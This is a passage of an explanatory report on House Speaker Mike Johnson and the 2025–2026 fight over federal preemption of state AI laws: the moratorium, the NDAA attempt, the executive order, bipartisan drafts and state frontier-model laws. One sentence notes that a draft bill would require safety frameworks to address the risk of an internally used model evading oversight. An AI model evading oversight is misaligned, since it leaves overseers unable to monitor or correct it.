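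Still, more than 50 Republicans went on record against a measure that their leaders and the White House had backed, and only Tillis voted to keep it. His vote was not simply loyalty to the bill, because he voted against the whole package later that day. It passed 51–50 shortly after noon, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie and Collins, Tillis and Rand Paul of Kentucky the only Republicans opposed. One more Republican no vote would have defeated the bill, so Thune had little reason to fight for a provision that divided his members.

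### The House accepts the Senate's bill

On July 3, Johnson brought the Senate's bill, which no longer contained the AI provision, to a vote in the House. It passed by 218 votes to 214 (Voteview, *119th Congress > House > Vote 189*, 2025), and Trump signed it the next day. All 212 Democrats voted no, along with two Republicans, Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania. Greene, who had promised to oppose the bill only if the AI provision stayed in it, voted yes. She celebrated the Senate's decision in a post quoted by The Markup (2025): "Federalism is preserved and humans are safe for now."

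Johnson is not known to have commented publicly at the time on the loss of the provision. After the Senate vote, he spoke about the bill as a whole, saying senators "went a little further than many of us would have preferred" (Phillips (2025)). He could have been referring in part to the AI provision, but the Senate had also changed the bill's tax and Medicaid sections, which mattered more to most of his members. He promised to do "everything possible" to pass the amended bill.

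Johnson's decision to accept the Senate's text is weak evidence that he had changed his mind about AI. Any change by the House would have sent the bill back to a Senate that had just passed it on a tie-breaking vote, and Republicans wanted it signed by July 4. Restoring the moratorium on state AI laws would have put the tax cuts at risk for a provision that 99 senators had voted to remove. Johnson could also no longer cite the president's support for the moratorium. When the Associated Press asked the White House about its removal, the White House replied that Trump was "fully supportive" of the Senate's bill.

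The provision might well have survived in the House if the Senate had kept it. If Greene had been the only member to change her vote, the bill would still have passed, 217–215, and Johnson would have had to lose one more member's vote for it to fail. Kohler counts the House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line conservatives, among the provision's opponents, but its chairman, Andy Harris of Maryland, told Caldwell in late June that the issue was "not going to be a deal-breaker for anyone," though it was for Greene.

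## The defense bill attempt and the search for a separate federal law

House Republican leaders returned to preemption in November 2025, less than five months after the Senate's 99–1 vote. They hoped to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy bill. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than six decades, and members often attach unrelated measures that would struggle to pass on their own. The NDAA does not go through budget reconciliation, so the Byrd rule did not apply.

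### The attempt, November 17 to December 7

House Majority Leader Steve Scalise of Louisiana disclosed the plan to Punchbowl News on November 17. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that leaders were seeking support for language that would again block states from enforcing their AI laws. Negotiators expected to finish the defense bill by the end of that week. Trump endorsed the idea on Truth Social the next evening, calling for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" and telling Congress to "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill."

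Trump and Scalise were describing different things. A federal standard requires someone to write federal rules, whereas the House plan, as Quinlan described it, was another ban on enforcing state rules. The leaders never published a text that would have settled the matter. Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) noted on December 4, after the attempt had failed, that the wording was still unclear. The lack of a text was a serious weakness because the first ban had contained drafting errors and some members had regretted missing that provision.

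The White House was also preparing to act without Congress. A draft executive order that circulated in November would have set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and withheld federal money from states whose laws were "onerous". The money included broadband funds left over after states paid for their construction projects, a total of $21 billion according to Broadband Breakfast. Congressional Republicans reportedly asked the White House to delay the order while they worked on the defense bill, and Trump did not sign it that month.

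Opponents from the summer quickly organized again. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called the proposal "a poison pill" on the day Scalise disclosed it. In late November a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general wrote to Johnson and the other congressional leaders, asking them to reject any ban on state AI laws, and hundreds of state legislators sent Congress a similar letter. Republican opponents included Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Senator Josh Hawley and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene.

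On December 2 Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place for this to fit," though he said leaders were "still looking at other places because there's still an interest." Bloomberg Law's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) treated this as a defeat for a coalition of technology companies that the White House's AI chief supported. The final defense bill, which negotiators published on December 7, did not preempt state AI laws.

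### Why a defense bill was a poor vehicle

The NDAA needs votes from both parties, and preemption had very few Democratic supporters. In the Senate, Republicans needed at least seven Democrats to overcome a filibuster, and one more for every Republican who voted no. In July the whole Democratic caucus had opposed even Cruz's weaker version.

Johnson could not rely on his own party in the House either. The House passed the final NDAA on December 10 by 312 votes to 112, but only 197 Republicans voted for it, too few to pass it on their own. That was after preemption, the most divisive AI provision, had been dropped. Had it stayed in, Johnson would probably have lost some of those Republicans and many of the 115 Democrats who voted yes.

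Supporters were counting on the bill's importance to get the provision passed. This works when opponents dislike a provision only mildly, since few members will vote against military pay over a clause they can live with. But if opponents object strongly and leaders care more about the bill than the clause, the leaders give up the clause. The day before Scalise's concession, Everett (2025) wrote in *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress* that congressional leaders would not let the AI dispute sink the defense bill, and that Trump might turn to executive action if they dropped the language.

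Republicans might have reached a deal with Democrats by offering binding safety duties for AI developers, or protections for children, in exchange for limits on state law. But such a deal takes months to draft, and Scalise disclosed the plan when negotiators were trying to finish the bill. Even the deal between Blackburn and Cruz, both Republicans, had lasted only about a day.

Johnson's main argument for preemption was about competition with China, and a defense bill is a natural place for a measure that protects a military advantage. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology therefore went too far when he told Quinlan that "no argument" could connect the proposal with defense. Still, the China argument would have suited a narrow provision on the most powerful models much better than another ban as broad as the House's first one.

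### Johnson's own part

Scalise spoke for the attempt throughout. The accounts by Quinlan, Everett, Bloomberg Law and Broadband Breakfast quote him or refer to "House GOP leaders," and none quotes Johnson. Everett's article opens with a photograph of Johnson but attributes the effort to the leaders as a group, acting at Trump's request. Two days into the attempt, Walter said that prominent Republicans such as Johnson and Senate Majority Leader John Thune had not done much to advocate for it.

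Johnson very likely approved of the attempt to add preemption to the defense bill. Scalise is unlikely to have sought votes for a major provision against the Speaker's wishes, and Johnson had defended a broader ban in June. A Speaker also has a say over which unrelated measures go into the final NDAA. Johnson brought the bill to the floor without the provision, but nothing in the public record shows that he wrote the language, gathered votes for it or decided to drop it.

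Johnson's silence may have been routine, since majority leaders handle the floor schedule and often speak for the leadership on pending bills. Or he may have wanted to keep his distance from an idea that many Republican governors had opposed in June. The available evidence does not favor either explanation.

### The executive order and the White House framework

Trump signed the executive order on December 11, 2025, four days after the defense bill's text came out. An executive order can direct federal agencies but cannot cancel a state statute, so this one put pressure on the states instead. It told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to identify the state laws it found onerous and to deny leftover broadband money to the states that had them. A state willing to go to court and forgo the money could keep enforcing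 its laws unless a judge ruled against it.

The order also instructed White House advisers to recommend a federal law that would preempt conflicting state AI laws, with exceptions for some subjects, including child safety. The administration released its framework for Congress on March 20, 2026. Johnson endorsed it the same day in a joint statement with Scalise and three committee chairmen, Brett Guthrie, Jim Jordan and Brian Babin. The House Judiciary Committee published the statement as *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026).

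The five leaders wrote that "Congress must take action" to beat China in the AI race. They promised innovators "much-needed certainty" and said they looked forward to "working across the aisle." They did not mention state laws or preemption. But the White House had set out to recommend preemption, so by endorsing its framework the leaders in effect endorsed the idea. They did not say which state laws should be preempted, for how long, or what duties companies would take on.

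The offer to work with Democrats was a change of method. House Republicans had passed the moratorium on state AI laws without Democratic votes, but a separate federal law would need some Democratic votes in the Senate, so supporters of preemption had to find out what Democrats would accept in return.

### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

Johnson expressed optimism about a federal AI law on June 3, 2026. The next day Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Trahan had corrected Greene at the June 2025 hearing. Two more members from each party joined in releasing the draft. There is no public record that Johnson endorsed it.

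For three years, the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated the use and deployment of AI, so laws on campaign deepfakes or employers' use of software to screen applicants would apparently have survived. The House's first ban would have stopped states from enforcing civil laws of both kinds.

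An explanatory document from Trahan's office listed several laws the draft would displace, including California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of California's SB 942, on marking AI-generated content. California, New York and Illinois laws on the safety of the most advanced ("frontier") models would be "federalized." Roll Call noted that the draft did not distinguish this term from preemption. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal standards, but state legislatures could not have set stricter ones.

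In return, the draft would have imposed binding federal duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Each would have had to publish a framework explaining how it judged whether a model posed a "catastrophic risk," defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The framework would also have had to cover the security of the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), the handling of serious safety incidents, and the risk that a model used inside the company might evade oversight. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) added that the largest laboratories would face audits twice a year.

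This was a much better deal for supporters of regulation than either version from 2025. There was now a federal bill to read, which Greene had lacked in June 2025. The expiry date also meant that companies that wanted to keep their relief from state law would have had to return to Congress within three years.

Opponents still thought the bill would preempt too much state law for the protections it offered. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the floor that state laws provide into "a federal ceiling." His group had already run ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI legislation. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the bill's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts." Tech Times reported that House Democrats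 rejected the draft within hours.

Some groups also argued that the preemption would reach further than its sponsors said, and the text partly supports them. Development and deployment are hard to separate when a company can obey a rule about a product only by changing how it trains the model. If a state barred chatbots from encouraging self-harm, a developer might well argue that the state was regulating development. The word "specifically" would have helped the state's case, but a court would again have had to decide which of the two the law regulated.

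On July 23 Obernolte and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a smaller bill taken from the draft, with Trahan among the original cosponsors. It would set national standards for transparency, independent audits and incident reports, with requirements that vary by the size of the developer. The sponsors say in their summary that uniform standards would avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. Johnson and Scalise had the most influence over which bills did reach the floor.

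### Johnson's position in September 2026

By September the debate had moved to whether AI development itself should slow down, and "moratorium" now meant a pause in building AI systems. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a slower pace in a September 12 essay, and the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slowing down. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats wanted Johnson to delay a recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards.

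On September 13, Johnson told CNN that Congress should resist "jumping in and imposing some sort of emergency moratorium" and that AI companies could halt their work whenever they chose. He told NBC that he would call members back for a vote "if we had a solution." He wanted "some guardrails," but not if they meant losing the country's lead over China. *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) also reports him saying that the companies did not agree on what the guardrails should be and that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than they were to understand the technology.

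Hakeem Jeffries of New York, the House Democratic leader, replied on ABC the same day. "We should take decisive action now so that we can slow down," he said, and noted that the companies' own chief executives had acknowledged the need. He announced a meeting of House Democrats for that Tuesday but did not describe a bill.

Johnson had a fair point about haste, since a law written in a week to stop a technology could easily do so badly. His suggestion that companies stop on their own is less convincing. A company that pauses alone may lose customers and staff to one that does not, and competitors who agree to pause together may break antitrust law. Senators had tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to that year's defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Congress also had other proposals to consider. The FRONTIER Act would have required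 some of the guardrails Johnson said he wanted, though it would not have slowed development.

On the morning of September 29, before a White House meeting with Trump and technology executives, Johnson said of AI guardrails, "I hope it's voluntary," according to Political Wire's *Mike Johnson Hopes AI Guardrails Are ‘Voluntary’* (2026), which cited CNBC. After the meeting, he praised the industry's statement of principles and promised that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel" and continue to deliberate. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that he did not commit to any legislation. Trump and the executives signed a joint commitment that made each company responsible for the safety of its own technology and stated that it might make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law.

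On the same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate for unanimous consent, which a single objection can block, to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board. The board would have had the power to set enforceable standards and access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release. Cruz objected. He said he was working on his own bill on catastrophic risk with Thune and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and that federal standards "must also address the burgeoning patchwork of state laws."

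Johnson's preference for voluntary guardrails does not fit well with his case for preemption. In June 2025 he said Congress needed time to write a federal law properly, but fifteen months later he thought the companies should lead. Voluntary commitments do not override state laws, so without a federal statute the states would keep setting binding rules for AI developers.

### State laws and the end of Johnson's speakership

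Three large states have used that freedom. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It places similar duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but gives them 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits, which will begin in 2028.

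All three laws come from Democratic states, as Johnson had warned in 2025, but they look less like a patchwork than he suggested because they cover much the same companies and require much the same documents. A developer can meet both reporting deadlines by following New York's, and an audit done for Illinois will not conflict with anything California requires. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would have put many of the same duties into federal law. Companies might still prefer one regulator to three, and the differences could grow as more states legislate.

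The defense bill has not revived preemption so far. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the fiscal 2027 NDAA (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*), but there has been no public report of either version containing language that preempts state AI laws. Neither the Obernolte–Trahan draft nor the FRONTIER Act has become law. On November 19, Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Republican, and Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, released an outline for a different AI safety bill.

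Johnson will not be Speaker when Congress takes it up. Whisnant (2026) reported in *Mike Johnson makes announcement about his future* that Republicans lost the House on November 3 and that Johnson told his staff the next morning he would leave the leadership. House Republicans have chosen Jordan, who signed the March statement with Johnson, to lead them in the minority. Johnson remains Speaker until the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027. Any AI bill that has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.
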